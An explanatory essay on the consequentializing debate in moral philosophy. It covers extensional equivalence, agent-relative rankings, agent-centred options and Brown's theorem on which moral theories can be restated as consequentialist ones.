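# Extensional equivalence of moral theories and the consequentializing debate

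## What does it mean for two moral theories to agree on every case?

Two moral theories are extensionally equivalent when they imply the same verdict on every possible act, whatever reasons their defenders offer for those verdicts. The notion matters most in a debate about consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's rightness depends on how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives. Some philosophers hold that one can "consequentialize" any plausible rival to consequentialism by building a consequentialist theory that is extensionally equivalent to it.

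If they are right, a familiar view of ethics, which Baumann calls the Textbook View in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, needs correcting. On this view, the main traditions of moral theory disagree both about which acts are right and about what makes them right. Equivalence would remove only the first disagreement.

### Abe's promise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry describes a case that raises most of the issues in the debate. Abe, Bert and Carl have each made a promise. Bert and Carl will each break theirs unless Abe prevents it by breaking his own. The three promises are equally serious, and nothing else depends on Abe's choice.

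A classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by the total of pleasure minus pain. Two people will be let down if Abe keeps his promise and one if he breaks it, so if each disappointment hurts about equally, he ought to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry explains that, for the classical utilitarian, what makes promise-breaking wrong is its future effect on people, and the past promise matters only through that effect.

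Even if a consequentialist looked beyond pleasure and thought broken promises bad in themselves, that alone would not make her side with common sense. If one broken promise is bad in itself, two are worse, other things being equal, so the case for breaking Abe's promise is as strong as before.

Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A consequentialist who wants to minimize broken promises tells him to break it, and a deontologist tells him to keep it. The deontologist can grant that a world with one broken promise is better than a world with two. She denies that this settles what Abe should do, because he is responsible for keeping his own promise, not Bert's or Carl's. The two theorists may therefore agree about every fact, and even about which outcome is better, and still disagree about whether Abe should keep his promise.

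### The vocabulary

A deontic verdict is a judgment that an act is required, permitted, forbidden or supererogatory (beyond duty). Such a verdict, for example "Abe is forbidden to break his promise", bears directly on what to do. "It would be better if fewer promises were broken" is not a deontic verdict, because it ranks outcomes and bears directly on what to prefer.

Consequentialism here means act-consequentialism, the view that an act is permitted if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and that it is permitted for that reason. Moore gave an early version in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* (1903), on which a permitted act is one that will not cause less good than any possible alternative. Act-consequentialism doesn't specify how to rank outcomes. A utilitarian ranks them by everyone's pleasure and an ethical egoist by how good they are for the agent, and both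 are consequentialists. Someone who ranks outcomes by the number of goats in Texas, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is also a consequentialist, though the ranking is absurd.

On a deontological theory, some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome, where "best" means best overall, from no particular person's standpoint. In the standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and a deontologist forbids it. Definitions of deontology vary. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, defines it by its prohibitions and their ultimate source in a duty to respect persons, so a theory can be both deontological and consequentialist. Here the two terms refer to rival theories, and the deontologist holds that something other than the ranking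 of outcomes, such as a promise or the victim's right, makes the act wrong.

A constraint is a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches of the same kind. Abe's duty is a constraint if he must keep his promise even when breaking it would prevent two other promises from being broken. A constraint is stronger than an ordinary prohibition, as a variant of the surgeon's case shows. In the original case the five are ill, so a consequentialist can forbid the operation by ranking one killing as worse than five deaths that are not killings. In the variant, the five are dying because someone tried to murder them, so there will be five killings if the surgeon does nothing and one if she operates. Counting killings as especially bad now favours the operation, yet most people still think it wrong.

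An agent-centred option is a permission not to bring about the best outcome. Suppose someone in moderate pain owns two opioid tablets and needs both because they have built up a tolerance. Two strangers in the same pain need one tablet each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but most people think the owner may keep them. There are also options to sacrifice oneself. For example, a person with a severe headache may give their last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache. Utilitarianism rules out both options, since it requires the first person to give up the tablets and the second to take the aspirin.

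The last piece of vocabulary is a formal device. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, represents a moral theory by a rightness function, a rule that takes the set of acts available to an agent and returns those that are permitted. Write R for the function, with the agent's name attached. Then for the deontologist

R_Abe({keep, break}) = {keep}

and for the utilitarian

R_Abe({keep, break}) = {break}.

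In the tablet case, a theory with the agent-centred option returns both acts. If the function returns only one act, that act is required. If it returns none, the agent faces a moral dilemma, a situation in which every choice is wrong.

A rightness function records only whether each act is permitted, so it cannot show that an act goes beyond duty. Two theories could both permit giving the tablets away while only one counts it as going beyond duty, so their verdicts would differ even though their rightness functions were the same. Brown's definition of consequentialism is also weaker than the one above. It requires only that the right acts and the acts that maximize the good necessarily coincide, and drops the claim that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. He chose this weaker definition to make things as easy as possible for the philosophers he is arguing against.

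### Three grades of agreement

Two moral theories can agree on a handful of examples without agreeing on every case. For example, one principle about promises is to minimize the number of broken promises overall, and another is never to break a promise of one's own. In each row, Abe chooses between keeping and breaking his promise.

| What happens if Abe breaks his promise | Broken promises if he keeps / breaks | Fewest broken promises overall | Never break your own |
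|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing else changes | 0 / 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2. Abe gains a free afternoon | 0 / 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 3. A crowd of strangers has more fun | 0 / 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 4. Bert breaks his promise too | 0 / 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 5. Bert and Carl both break theirs too | 0 / 3 | Keep | Keep |
| 6. Bert and Carl keep promises they would otherwise break | 2 / 1 | **Break** | **Keep** |

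Someone who had thought of only the first five cases could not tell the principles apart by their verdicts. Agreement of this kind, on a finite list of judged cases, is the weakest form of agreement.

The next grade is agreement on all actual cases, meaning every choice that anyone has faced or ever will face. Even agreement this extensive can be accidental. If nobody ever faced a situation like case 6, the two principles would never give different verdicts in practice. They would still imply different things about Abe, and a philosopher could show the difference just by describing him.

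Two moral theories are extensionally equivalent only if they agree on all *possible* cases. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, quotes a formulation that requires the two theories to give the same deontic verdicts in every possible world, including verdicts about what goes beyond duty. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. If two theories meet this requirement, there is no case on which they differ, so a thought experiment can count against both but can't favour one over the other.

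Showing that two theories agree on every case takes an argument, because a table can list only finitely many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a utilitarian and a believer who holds that an act is permitted if and only if it accords with God's will, and that God wills people to maximize pleasure. Suppose that in every possible world, an act accords with God's will exactly when it maximizes pleasure. Then the believer and the utilitarian permit the same acts in every possible case. More generally, if two features of acts necessarily go together, a theory that makes one of them the test of permissibility will permit the same acts as a theory that uses the other.

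That argument depends on the word "necessarily." Suppose instead that God wills that we maximize pleasure but might have willed something else. Then the two theories agree about every actual case but disagree about a possible world in which God wills cruelty, because the believer, unlike the utilitarian, would have to say that cruelty is right in that world.

Theorists have some freedom in deciding which choices count as possible. Brown counts any agent paired with any finite, non-empty set of possible worlds as a choice, which includes the choice never to have existed. He admits that this is unrealistic. Counting more choices as possible also makes it harder for two theories to agree on all of them.

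### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

So far we have treated a moral theory as a way of classifying acts. People also want a theory to help them decide what to do, and a theory can do one without the other. A criterion of rightness states what makes acts right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who attack utilitarianism as unworkable in practice confuse the two.

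In investing, for example, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to pick one may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Brown's example is falling asleep, which people tend to do worse the harder they try. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all said they did not expect people to work out the general happiness before each act. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, goes further, arguing that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, though he adds that it can be awkward for an act-consequentialist to prescribe rules and then give them no part in the criterion.

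A utilitarian who took that advice might teach her children to keep their promises and not to calculate the consequences. In ordinary life she would be hard to tell from a deontologist, but the similarity is in how they decide what to do. If Abe, raised this way, kept his promise while Bert and Carl broke theirs, she would have to conclude that a good habit had led him to act wrongly.

Extensional equivalence is a relation between two theories' criteria for right action, so people who hold equivalent theories may still deliberate differently. A utilitarian might estimate pleasures, for example, while a believer whose theory gives the same verdicts reads scripture.

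Even "criterion" covers two things. Sachs distinguishes a moral principle, which gives necessary or sufficient conditions for an act to be right, from a "determination claim", which identifies the facts that ground its rightness. A theory's right-maker is the feature it says grounds rightness. The utilitarian's and the believer's principles pick out the same acts, but the utilitarian's right-maker is the ranking of outcomes and the believer's is God's will. Two theories that agree on every case must have matching conditions for rightness, but they can still disagree about what grounds it.

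### The equivalence thesis

The idea that consequentialism could be extended to cover its rivals predates the term "consequentializing". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore already compared acts "together with" their consequences, so any value in the act itself counted toward the total. Baumann traces the later history in *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of his book. Andrew Oldenquist argued in 1966 that almost anything a person does can count either as an action or as the consequence of one. Lying, for example, is a consequence of speaking in a certain way. (Baumann thinks this is closer to redefining "consequence" than to broadening it.) In work from 1982 and 1983, Amartya Sen included the fulfilment of rights in the evaluation of outcomes and let that evaluation depend on who is making it. The resulting ranking is agent-relative, meaning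 that it may differ from person to person, whereas a utilitarian's ranking is agent-neutral, the same for everybody. John Broome argued in 1991 that a theory built on a ranking of better and worse need not be agent-neutral. Then Dreier, in *Structures of normative theories* (1993), gave a general recipe for copying a non-consequentialist theory and called this consequentializing.

The modern claim is that for every plausible non-consequentialist theory (the target theory) there is a consequentialist theory (its counterpart theory) that gives the same deontic verdict on every possible act. Douglas Portmore calls this the Deontic Equivalence Thesis, and James Dreier calls it the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) argues for it by moving whatever the target theory treats as relevant to the deontic status of acts into the ranking of outcomes.

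According to the thesis, each target theory has its own consequentialist counterpart, so Kant's theory, common-sense morality and the Ten Commandments would each have a different one. These counterparts disagree with one another as much as the targets do. The thesis is only that a target and its counterpart agree on every case, though some of its defenders also argue that the two are the same theory.

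The thesis also depends on which theories count as "plausible". Brown proved that, on his definition of consequentialism, several familiar kinds of theory have no consequentialist counterpart, including those that allow moral dilemmas. Dreier replies that theories allowing dilemmas aren't plausible. Defenders can make that reply about a few kinds of theory, but Baumann notes that their thesis stops being interesting if they dismiss too many theories as implausible.

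In Abe's case, the thesis implies that some ranking of outcomes places the world where he keeps his promise and two others break theirs above the world where only he breaks his. The same theory must also not require Bert, when he faces his own choice, to break his promise so that Abe keeps his.

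## How is a deontological theory turned into a consequentialist one?

The deontologist forbids Abe to break his promise, even though Bert and Carl will break theirs if he keeps it. She would also forbid Bert or Carl to break his promise if he were in Abe's position. A consequentialist who wants to reach the same verdicts must keep her criterion of rightness, but she can change what she counts as part of an outcome and how she ranks outcomes.

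### Counting the act as part of its outcome

Suppose Abe could break a promise without affecting anyone's happiness. A deontologist would still forbid it. A consequentialist who considers only people's happiness would judge the two outcomes equally good and permit it. To match the deontologist's verdict, she has to count the broken promise itself as part of the outcome.

A consequentializer might try to treat the breaking of a promise as an effect of an act, as Oldenquist's argument in *Rules and consequences* (1966) would allow. Say Abe had agreed to help a friend move house but stayed in bed that morning. If lying is a consequence of speaking, then Abe's breaking his promise could be a consequence of his staying in bed.

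In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann recounts an objection that Atwell made in 1969. Oldenquist's model divides cheating in an exam into a series of events, such as writing likely answers on cards and looking at the cards during the exam. Atwell replied that these events make up the cheating, but that the cheating is not identical to any of them or to the whole series. This seems right, because a student in an open-book exam could write the same cards and look at them in the same order without cheating.

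Consequentializers today mostly follow Dreier, who drops the claim that an act must cause its consequences. If Abe breaks his promise, his act causes his friend's disappointment. It doesn't cause the fact that he has broken a promise in the same way, but that fact still holds because of what he did. Dreier calls such a fact a constitutive consequence. His example is someone practising her badminton serve. The practice makes her fitter and more accurate, but she may also value having practised as part of what makes her life good.

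On this broad understanding, an act's outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) contrasts this with the narrow outcome, which contains only the act's downstream effects, and explains why consequentializers need the broad one. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing him is wrong. The effects can't make the outcome of pushing worse, since one death is better than five. The past can't either, because it is the same whatever you do. That leaves only the act of killing, which the narrow outcome excludes.

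If the act counts as part of the outcome, a consequentialist can hold that a broken promise is bad in itself, and she can forbid Abe to break one even when doing so would affect nobody's happiness. But she still can't forbid him to break one promise to prevent two others from being broken.

### Why no fixed weights work

As long as every broken promise counts equally, Abe must break his. Perhaps, then, some people's promises should count for more. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the badness of a broken promise by Abe, Bert and Carl respectively. The theory forbids Abe to break his promise only if

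*a* > *b* + *c*.

Now consider the mirror case, in which Bert can stop Abe and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. The deontologist forbids Bert to do it, so the copy also needs

*b* > *a* + *c*.

Adding the two inequalities gives

*a* + *b* > *a* + *b* + 2*c*,

which is true only if *c* is negative. In other words, the world would have to be better for Carl's breaking his promise. If nothing else were at stake, the theory would then require Carl to break it. *Going Algorithmic* makes the same point with two people, each of whose promises would have to outweigh the other's.

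This proof assumes that the badness of separate broken promises adds up. But even a non-additive ranking can't match the deontologist's verdicts if it is the same for everyone and compares outcomes only by who breaks a promise. Four of those verdicts are enough to show this.

1. Bert will break his promise whatever Abe does. Abe must still keep his own, so "only Bert breaks" ranks above "Abe and Bert break".
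2. Carl could stop Abe and Bert from breaking their promises by breaking his own. He must not, so "Abe and Bert break" ranks above "only Carl breaks".
3. Carl will break his promise whatever Abe does. Abe must still keep his own, so "only Carl breaks" ranks above "Abe and Carl break".
4. Bert could stop Abe and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. He must not, so "Abe and Carl break" ranks above "only Bert breaks".

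Put together, these verdicts place "only Bert breaks" above itself, which is impossible.

A shared ranking can avoid the circle if it distinguishes outcomes by the agent's reason for breaking a promise. In verdict 2, Carl would break his promise in order to prevent other people from breaking theirs, while in verdict 3 he breaks it for some ordinary reason. These would count as different outcomes, as would Bert's in verdicts 1 and 4. Dougherty (2013) and Setiya (2018) make a similar proposal about killing. They distinguish killing in order to prevent more killings from killing out of, say, revenge, and everyone can share the aim of avoiding the first kind above all.

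Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, replies with a case in which nobody kills to prevent killings. I can make sure I don't kill someone in revenge, or I can make sure you don't, but I can't do both. The shared ranking treats the two revenge killings alike, so it permits either choice. A constraint on killing requires me to make sure first that *I* don't kill. I think most deontologists would agree with Hammerton about what the constraint requires. If he is right, a shared ranking can copy some of the deontologist's verdicts but not all.

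### A ranking for each agent

The usual solution is to give each person their own ranking of outcomes. Suppose that in each person's ranking, their own broken promise is five times as bad as anyone else's. How bad an outcome is then depends on whose ranking we use.

| Who breaks a promise | Badness relative to Abe | Badness relative to Bert | Badness relative to Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Abe | 5 | 1 | 1 |
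| Only Bert | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Only Carl | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Bert and Carl | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Abe and Carl | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Abe and Bert | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In the original case Abe chooses between "only Abe" and "Bert and Carl", which score 5 and 2 relative to him, so he must keep his promise. In the mirror case Bert chooses between "only Bert" and "Abe and Carl", which also score 5 and 2 relative to him, so he must keep his promise too. The theory now gives the right verdict in all four cases listed above, because the verdicts don't all have to follow from a single ranking.

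The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a rationale for these rankings. Abe's special responsibility for his own promises gives him a reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his. A bystander has no such reason and should prefer the outcome with fewer broken promises.

Hammerton explains that only the value of outcomes is relative, not right and wrong, and everyone can accept the whole table. We assess each act by the ranking of the person who performs it. If Abe keeps his promise, things go worse relative to Bert (6 instead of 1), but Bert must still agree that Abe acted rightly.

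"Better relative to Abe" also does not mean "better for Abe." In an example of Hammerton's, a murderer will kill Azra and one other innocent person unless Azra kills a random innocent person. Killing would be better for Azra because she would survive, but it could still be worse relative to her because she would have become a killer. Some philosophers doubt that "better relative to" means anything outside moral theory, but ranking outcomes this way yields the deontologist's verdicts even if they are right.

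Agent-relative rankings can also copy special duties, such as a parent's duty to a child. Suppose Kimbo has one dose of antivenom, and a snake has bitten his daughter and two other children. His daughter needs the full dose, while the others need half each, and their parents are waiting to give it to them. Many people think he must save his daughter, even though more parents would save their children if he gave the dose away. A consequentialist can agree if, relative to each parent, an outcome in which that parent neglects their own child is worse than one in which several other parents neglect theirs.

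### A ranking for each moment

Now suppose all the promises are Abe's. He has promised to help Dina today and to help Emil and Fay next week. He knows that unless he breaks his promise to Dina, he will break the other two. On the ranking in the table, each of his own broken promises has a badness of 5. Keeping his promise to Dina therefore leads to a badness of 10 and breaking it to 5, so the theory requires him to break it.

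Many deontologists would also forbid Abe to break his promise to Dina now to prevent himself from breaking two promises next week. To match their verdict, the consequentialist can make the ranking depend on the time as well as the agent. Relative to Abe today, a promise he breaks today has a badness of 5, and every other broken promise, including his own next week, has a badness of 1. Breaking his promise to Dina therefore has a total badness of 5 and keeping it has a total of 2, so he must keep it. Next week, the badness of 5 will apply to the promises he could break then.

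Deontologists disagree about whether a constraint should work this way. Hammerton discusses the case of Raskolnikov, who knows that he will soon give in to an urge to kill several people, and that he can prevent this only by killing one innocent person now. On one view he should kill the one, because he will violate the constraint either way and should violate it as little as he can. On the other view he must not. If preventing someone else's murders can't justify killing an innocent person, it is hard to see why preventing his own should. Permitting the killing only when it reduces his own total seems to show more concern for his moral record than for the victim. I find the second view more convincing, but a consequentializer can reproduce either one, using a time-neutral ranking for the first and a time-relative ranking for the second.

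If Abe had made all three promises to Dina, it would seem fine to break one in order to keep the other two. Hammerton points out that this doesn't call for another kind of relativity, because everyone can see that the same person is owed all three promises and can take that into account in ranking the outcomes.

### Copying an absolute prohibition

A theory that gives an agent's own promise-breaking five times the weight of other people's reproduces only a moderate constraint. It forbids Abe to break his promise in order to prevent two, three or four other people from breaking theirs, but permits it when there are five and requires it when there are six. A larger weight raises the threshold. Portmore's chapter in the *Bloomsbury Handbook of Ethics* describes a theory that multiplies by 500 any harm an agent does by infringing a constraint. This theory forbids murdering one person even to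 prevent hundreds of other people from each committing a comparable murder.

A finite disvalue for breaking a promise cannot reproduce an absolute prohibition, because enough broken promises by other people would outweigh the agent's own. One solution is to make the disvalue infinite. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder describes an absolute constraint against lying in roughly these terms, with each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies.

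A theory that assigns infinite disvalue to breaking a promise can fail to rank a worse outcome below a better one, even when the agent knows exactly what will happen. Suppose Abe has made two incompatible promises, so that he will break one whatever he does, and breaking the second would also injure a passer-by. Both outcomes are infinitely bad, so the theory can't explain why he should avoid the injury.

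Lexical priority avoids this problem. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Each outcome is assigned a pair of numbers (*n*, *d*), where *n* is the number of promises the agent breaks now and *d* is the badness of everything else. The outcome with the smaller *n* ranks higher, and if the *n*s are equal, the one with the smaller *d* does. In the original case, keeping his promise gives Abe (0, 2) and breaking it gives him (1, 0), so he must keep it, and would have to even if the 2 were two million. When he has to break one promise or the other, *n* is 1 either way, so he must avoid the injury. The two methods also raise different problems when the agent is unsure what will happen.

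### Copying permissions with two rankings

Agent-centred options require a different device. The owner of the two opioid tablets may take them both or give one to each of the two strangers. If outcomes are ranked on a single scale of better and worse, both acts can be permitted only if their outcomes are equally good. But if the strangers' pain were then slightly worse, giving the tablets away would have the better outcome and become a duty, whereas on the common-sense view, the owner may still keep them.

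Consequentializers have typically responded by using two rankings and permitting an act unless a single alternative ranks higher on both. Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism (1993) ranks outcomes by total utility, or well-being, and by the utility of everyone except the agent. This permits people to sacrifice themselves. The person with the severe headache may give away their last aspirin, since keeping it would produce more utility overall but less for others. The theory doesn't permit the owner to keep the opioid tablets, though, because giving them away is better both overall and for others.

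Schefflerian utilitarianism, which Portmore describes, keeps the ranking by utility for others but replaces the ranking by total utility with one by "egoistically-adjusted" utility, in which the agent's own utility counts ten times as much as anyone else's. Suppose that relieving one person's pain is worth 10 units, and add a third option, in which the owner gives one tablet to a stranger and throws the other away.

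| Act | Relief for the owner | Relief for others | Total | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both tablets | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Give one to each stranger | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Give one away, throw one away | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The theory compares the second and fourth columns of numbers.

- Taking both tablets is permitted. Each of the other acts does more for others, but neither has a higher adjusted total.
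- Giving one to each stranger is permitted, because no other act does more for others.
- Giving one away and throwing the other away is forbidden, because giving both away beats it on both rankings, by 20 to 10 each time.

Taking both tablets is permitted and the wasteful act is forbidden, even though the wasteful act does more for others. This matches common sense, which suggests that the owner needn't make the sacrifice but shouldn't waste half of it if they do.

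The permission to favour oneself has a limit. If the same tablets could relieve eleven strangers, giving them away would have an adjusted total of 110, against 100 for keeping them, so keeping them would be forbidden. With ten strangers the adjusted totals would be equal, and the owner would still be permitted to keep the tablets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the number ten is arbitrary and that the second ranking looks ad hoc, because it serves only to avoid counterintuitive verdicts.

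This theory still fits the definition of act-consequentialism, because we can combine the two rankings into one relation. One outcome outranks another if and only if it is higher on both. Neither taking the tablets nor giving them away then outranks the other. They are not tied, since making the strangers' pain slightly worse still leaves neither above the other.

With two rankings, the theory can also count some acts as going beyond duty. Giving the tablets away is optional and does more for others than the owner is required to do. Portmore's handbook chapter applies the same reasoning to Edouard, who has $3,000 of disposable income a month. Schefflerian utilitarianism permits him to give $1,000 of it to charity, and giving all of it is supererogatory.

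The same chapter combines options with constraints by using both multipliers. Harm that the agent does by infringing a constraint counts 500 times, and the agent's own utility counts ten times in the second of the two rankings. A consequentializer has to watch how the multipliers interact, because they can offset each other. Suppose breaking a promise would lower the other person's utility by 1 unit and raise the agent's by 50. On the second ranking, the loss and the gain both count as 500, so keeping the promise is no better than breaking it, and the agent may break it. That seems reasonable for a trivial promise, but a stricter deontologist would reject it, and representing her theory would require a larger multiplier on the harm or a lexical rule.

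In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Portmore replaces the multipliers with reasons. One ranking reflects how much *moral* reason the agent has to want each outcome, and the other reflects how much reason the agent has to want it all things considered, including reasons of self-interest. An act is permitted if and only if no alternative has an outcome that ranks higher on both rankings.

Hurley's review of the book raises a worry that he traces to Shelly Kagan. If the owner's own pain gives them more reason overall to keep the tablets, then giving them away seems irrational, which is an odd thing to say about a generous act. Portmore's preferred reply is that many reasons are "imperfect". They support pursuing a worthwhile end by any of several equally good means, without favouring a particular act, so more than one choice can be rational. Hurley finds this reply surprising because other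 philosophers have considered it and concluded that it covers too few cases.

### The general recipe

So far we have adjusted the ranking one feature of the target theory at a time. Portmore's method of moving morally relevant features into the ranking also has a systematic version. He later called this version the Footian procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot.

The consequentializer derives the ranking of outcomes from the target theory's verdicts. For each choice an agent could face, the outcome of every permitted act ranks above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. Since the deontologist permits Abe to keep his promise and forbids him to break it, the outcome in which he keeps it ranks higher, relative to him and at that time. This doesn't require working out how much worse his own broken promise is than Bert's.

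The same procedure works for theories that have nothing to do with promises. A believer might think that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to obey the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent obeys the commandments above those in which the agent violates one. It also forbids lying, but on this theory lying is wrong because its outcome ranks below that of an available alternative.

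The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the target theory counts some acts as morally better than others, their outcomes should rank higher by a corresponding amount. This needs care when the theory includes options. Giving the tablets away is morally better than keeping them, but if its outcome simply outranked the other, keeping them would be forbidden. The consequentialist version therefore needs a second ranking in addition to the moral one.

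A consequentialist ranking must also be consistent, so no ranking of outcomes could match a theory that held act A to be morally better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Hurley argues that even some standard theories, including Kant's, can't be consequentialized. But where the procedure applies, the consequentialist version gives the same verdicts as the original theory in every possible case, because its ranking was derived from those verdicts.

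Philosophers consequentialize for three reasons. Earnest consequentializers find act-consequentialism compelling and want to keep it without accepting utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts. Notational consequentializers want to show that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in different words, and that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is therefore unimportant. Pragmatic consequentializers want a version of their theory that they can use with tools such as decision theory, and needn't believe that it explains why acts are right or wrong.

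## Can every moral theory be restated this way?

A consequentializer who derives her ranking from a theory's verdicts needs verdicts that fit into a ranking, and some theories' verdicts don't. Brown worked out exactly which patterns of verdicts fit.

### Brown's theorem

Brown assumes that each available act would lead to exactly one possible world, and he treats that world as the act's outcome, so choosing an act amounts to choosing a world. A choice situation consists of an agent i and a finite, non-empty set of worlds A. R_i(A) is the set of worlds in A that i is permitted to choose.

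A theory of the good is a complete ordering of all possible worlds, where x ≤ y means that y is at least as good as x. Completeness means that, for any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good. The ordering is also transitive, so if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. A rightness function *maximizes* an ordering if, in every choice situation, it permits all and only the worlds that are at least as good as every alternative. On this definition, a theory is consequentialist if its rightness function maximizes exactly one complete ordering.

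Brown lets the consequentializer define "the good" as whatever ought to be maximized, but argues that consequentialism can still be false. It then amounts to the claim that the thing that ought to be maximized ought to be maximized. This sounds empty, but it requires that exactly one thing ought to be maximized, so it is false if nothing ought to be or if more than one thing ought to be. Brown compares phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought all burning things give off. "The thing that burning releases is released by burning" sounds true by definition, but it is false if there is no such thing.

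Brown's theorem is that a theory is consequentialist if and only if it meets three conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | R_i(A) = R_j(A) | Any two agents who face the same worlds may choose the same ones |
| No moral dilemmas | R_i(A) ≠ ∅ | The agent may always choose something |
| Dominance | If x and y are in both A and B, and x ∈ R_i(A) but y ∉ R_i(A), then y ∉ R_i(B) | If x is right and y wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x |

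One direction is easy to prove. If a single ranking generates the verdicts, they are the same whoever is choosing, and any finite set of worlds has at least one world at the top. If x is at the top of a set and y is in that set but not at the top, then y ranks below x, so y can't be at the top of any other set that contains x.

For the other direction, Brown picks any agent and builds the ranking from that agent's choices between two worlds. Here x ≤ y means that the agent may choose y when the only alternatives are x and y. Since there are no dilemmas, the agent may choose at least one of any two worlds, so the ranking is complete.

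We show by contradiction that ≤ is transitive. If it weren't, there would be some x, y and z such that x ≤ y and y ≤ z but not x ≤ z. We then consider what the agent may choose from all three.

- The agent may not choose z. It is wrong in {x, z}, so x is right there, and by dominance z is wrong whenever x is available.
- The agent may not choose y. If y were right while z was wrong, dominance would make z wrong in {y, z}, but y ≤ z means that z is right in {y, z}.
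- The agent may not choose x. If x were right while y was wrong, dominance would make y wrong in {x, y}, but x ≤ y means that y is right in {x, y}.

That leaves the agent with nothing to choose, which is a dilemma, so the ranking must be transitive after all.

Larger sets follow the same pattern. If x is right in A, no other world in A can rank above it in a two-way choice, because dominance would then make x wrong in A. If x is wrong in A, some other world y is right there, and dominance makes x wrong in {x, y}, so x ranks below y. The right worlds in A are therefore exactly the top-ranked ones. No other ranking works, because it would differ from this one on some pair of worlds, and only one of the two rankings can match the verdict on a choice between that pair.

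The proof uses agent neutrality only in its last step, to extend the ranking from one agent to everyone. Without it, the proof still gives each agent exactly one complete ranking of their own. A consequentialist who accepts agent-relative rankings therefore needs only the other two conditions.

### Constraints without agent-relative rankings

If the alternatives are a world in which only Abe breaks a promise and another in which only Bert does, the deontologist requires Abe to choose the second and Bert to choose the first. This violates agent neutrality, as do special duties to one's own family.

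Brown considers whether agent-relative value could help. Two runners in a race share the goal of winning, though a different outcome would achieve it for each of them. Perhaps Abe and Bert also share a goal, keeping one's own promises. Centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual marked, can represent this shared goal. We rank centred worlds by how few promises the marked person breaks, and each agent chooses among the worlds centred on themselves.

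However, if one ranking of this kind gives the right verdicts, many do. Abe never has to choose between a world centred on himself and a world centred on Bert, so we can change how those worlds rank against each other without changing any verdict, and so no theory maximizes exactly one ranking. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are coherent but not consequentialist, because they imply that many things ought to be maximized, one for each agent.

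That is a weak reason to exclude them. The extra rankings differ only in comparisons that no choice could test, and each agent's ranking is still unique. On the broader definition of act-consequentialism, which lets rankings vary between agents, constraints pose no formal problem. Portmore takes this approach in *Consequentializing Constraints*, giving each agent the end of minimizing their own breaches of a constraint and giving that end priority over minimizing everyone's.

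In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard describes a more serious complaint that critics make. Consequentialism is attractive because it seems that you may always do what is best, but "best relative to you" is a different idea and may not have the same appeal. A consequentializer therefore has a reason to return to a ranking that everyone shares, on which killing to prevent killings is especially bad.

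Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, starts from a case in which the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. A deontologist thinks you must not, and she can add that a bystander should also hope you don't and should stop you if possible. Setiya similarly observes that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you generally shouldn't want anyone else to do it either. Chappell endorses this observation in a blog post, *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017). If everybody should have the same preference, agent-relative value seems unnecessary.

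Dougherty's ranking depends on what the killings cause. If one killing prevents two others, then other things being equal, an outcome with the one is worse than an outcome with the two. Someone who wants to bring about the best outcome, judged from no particular standpoint, would then refuse to kill the third stranger. Dougherty doesn't believe the ranking is correct, but he thinks it shows that consequentialists and deontologists needn't disagree about such cases.

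He also offers deontologists a rule that doesn't mention good or bad outcomes: each agent should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others. Hammerton (2017), in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, tests this rule with a case in which Tom and Mary are each about to kill someone to prevent further killings. You can stop them only by doing the same yourself, perhaps because the horror of it would make them give up. If the rule means you should minimize such killings, you must kill, but if it means you should avoid doing it yourself, the rule is agent-relative again.

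Dougherty's ranking handles this case, since your killing would prevent two others and so makes for the worse outcome. But the ranking still can't require you to prevent your own revenge killing rather than someone else's, as a constraint would, because neither killing prevents any others. Cox and Hammerton raise related objections to Setiya's version in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021).

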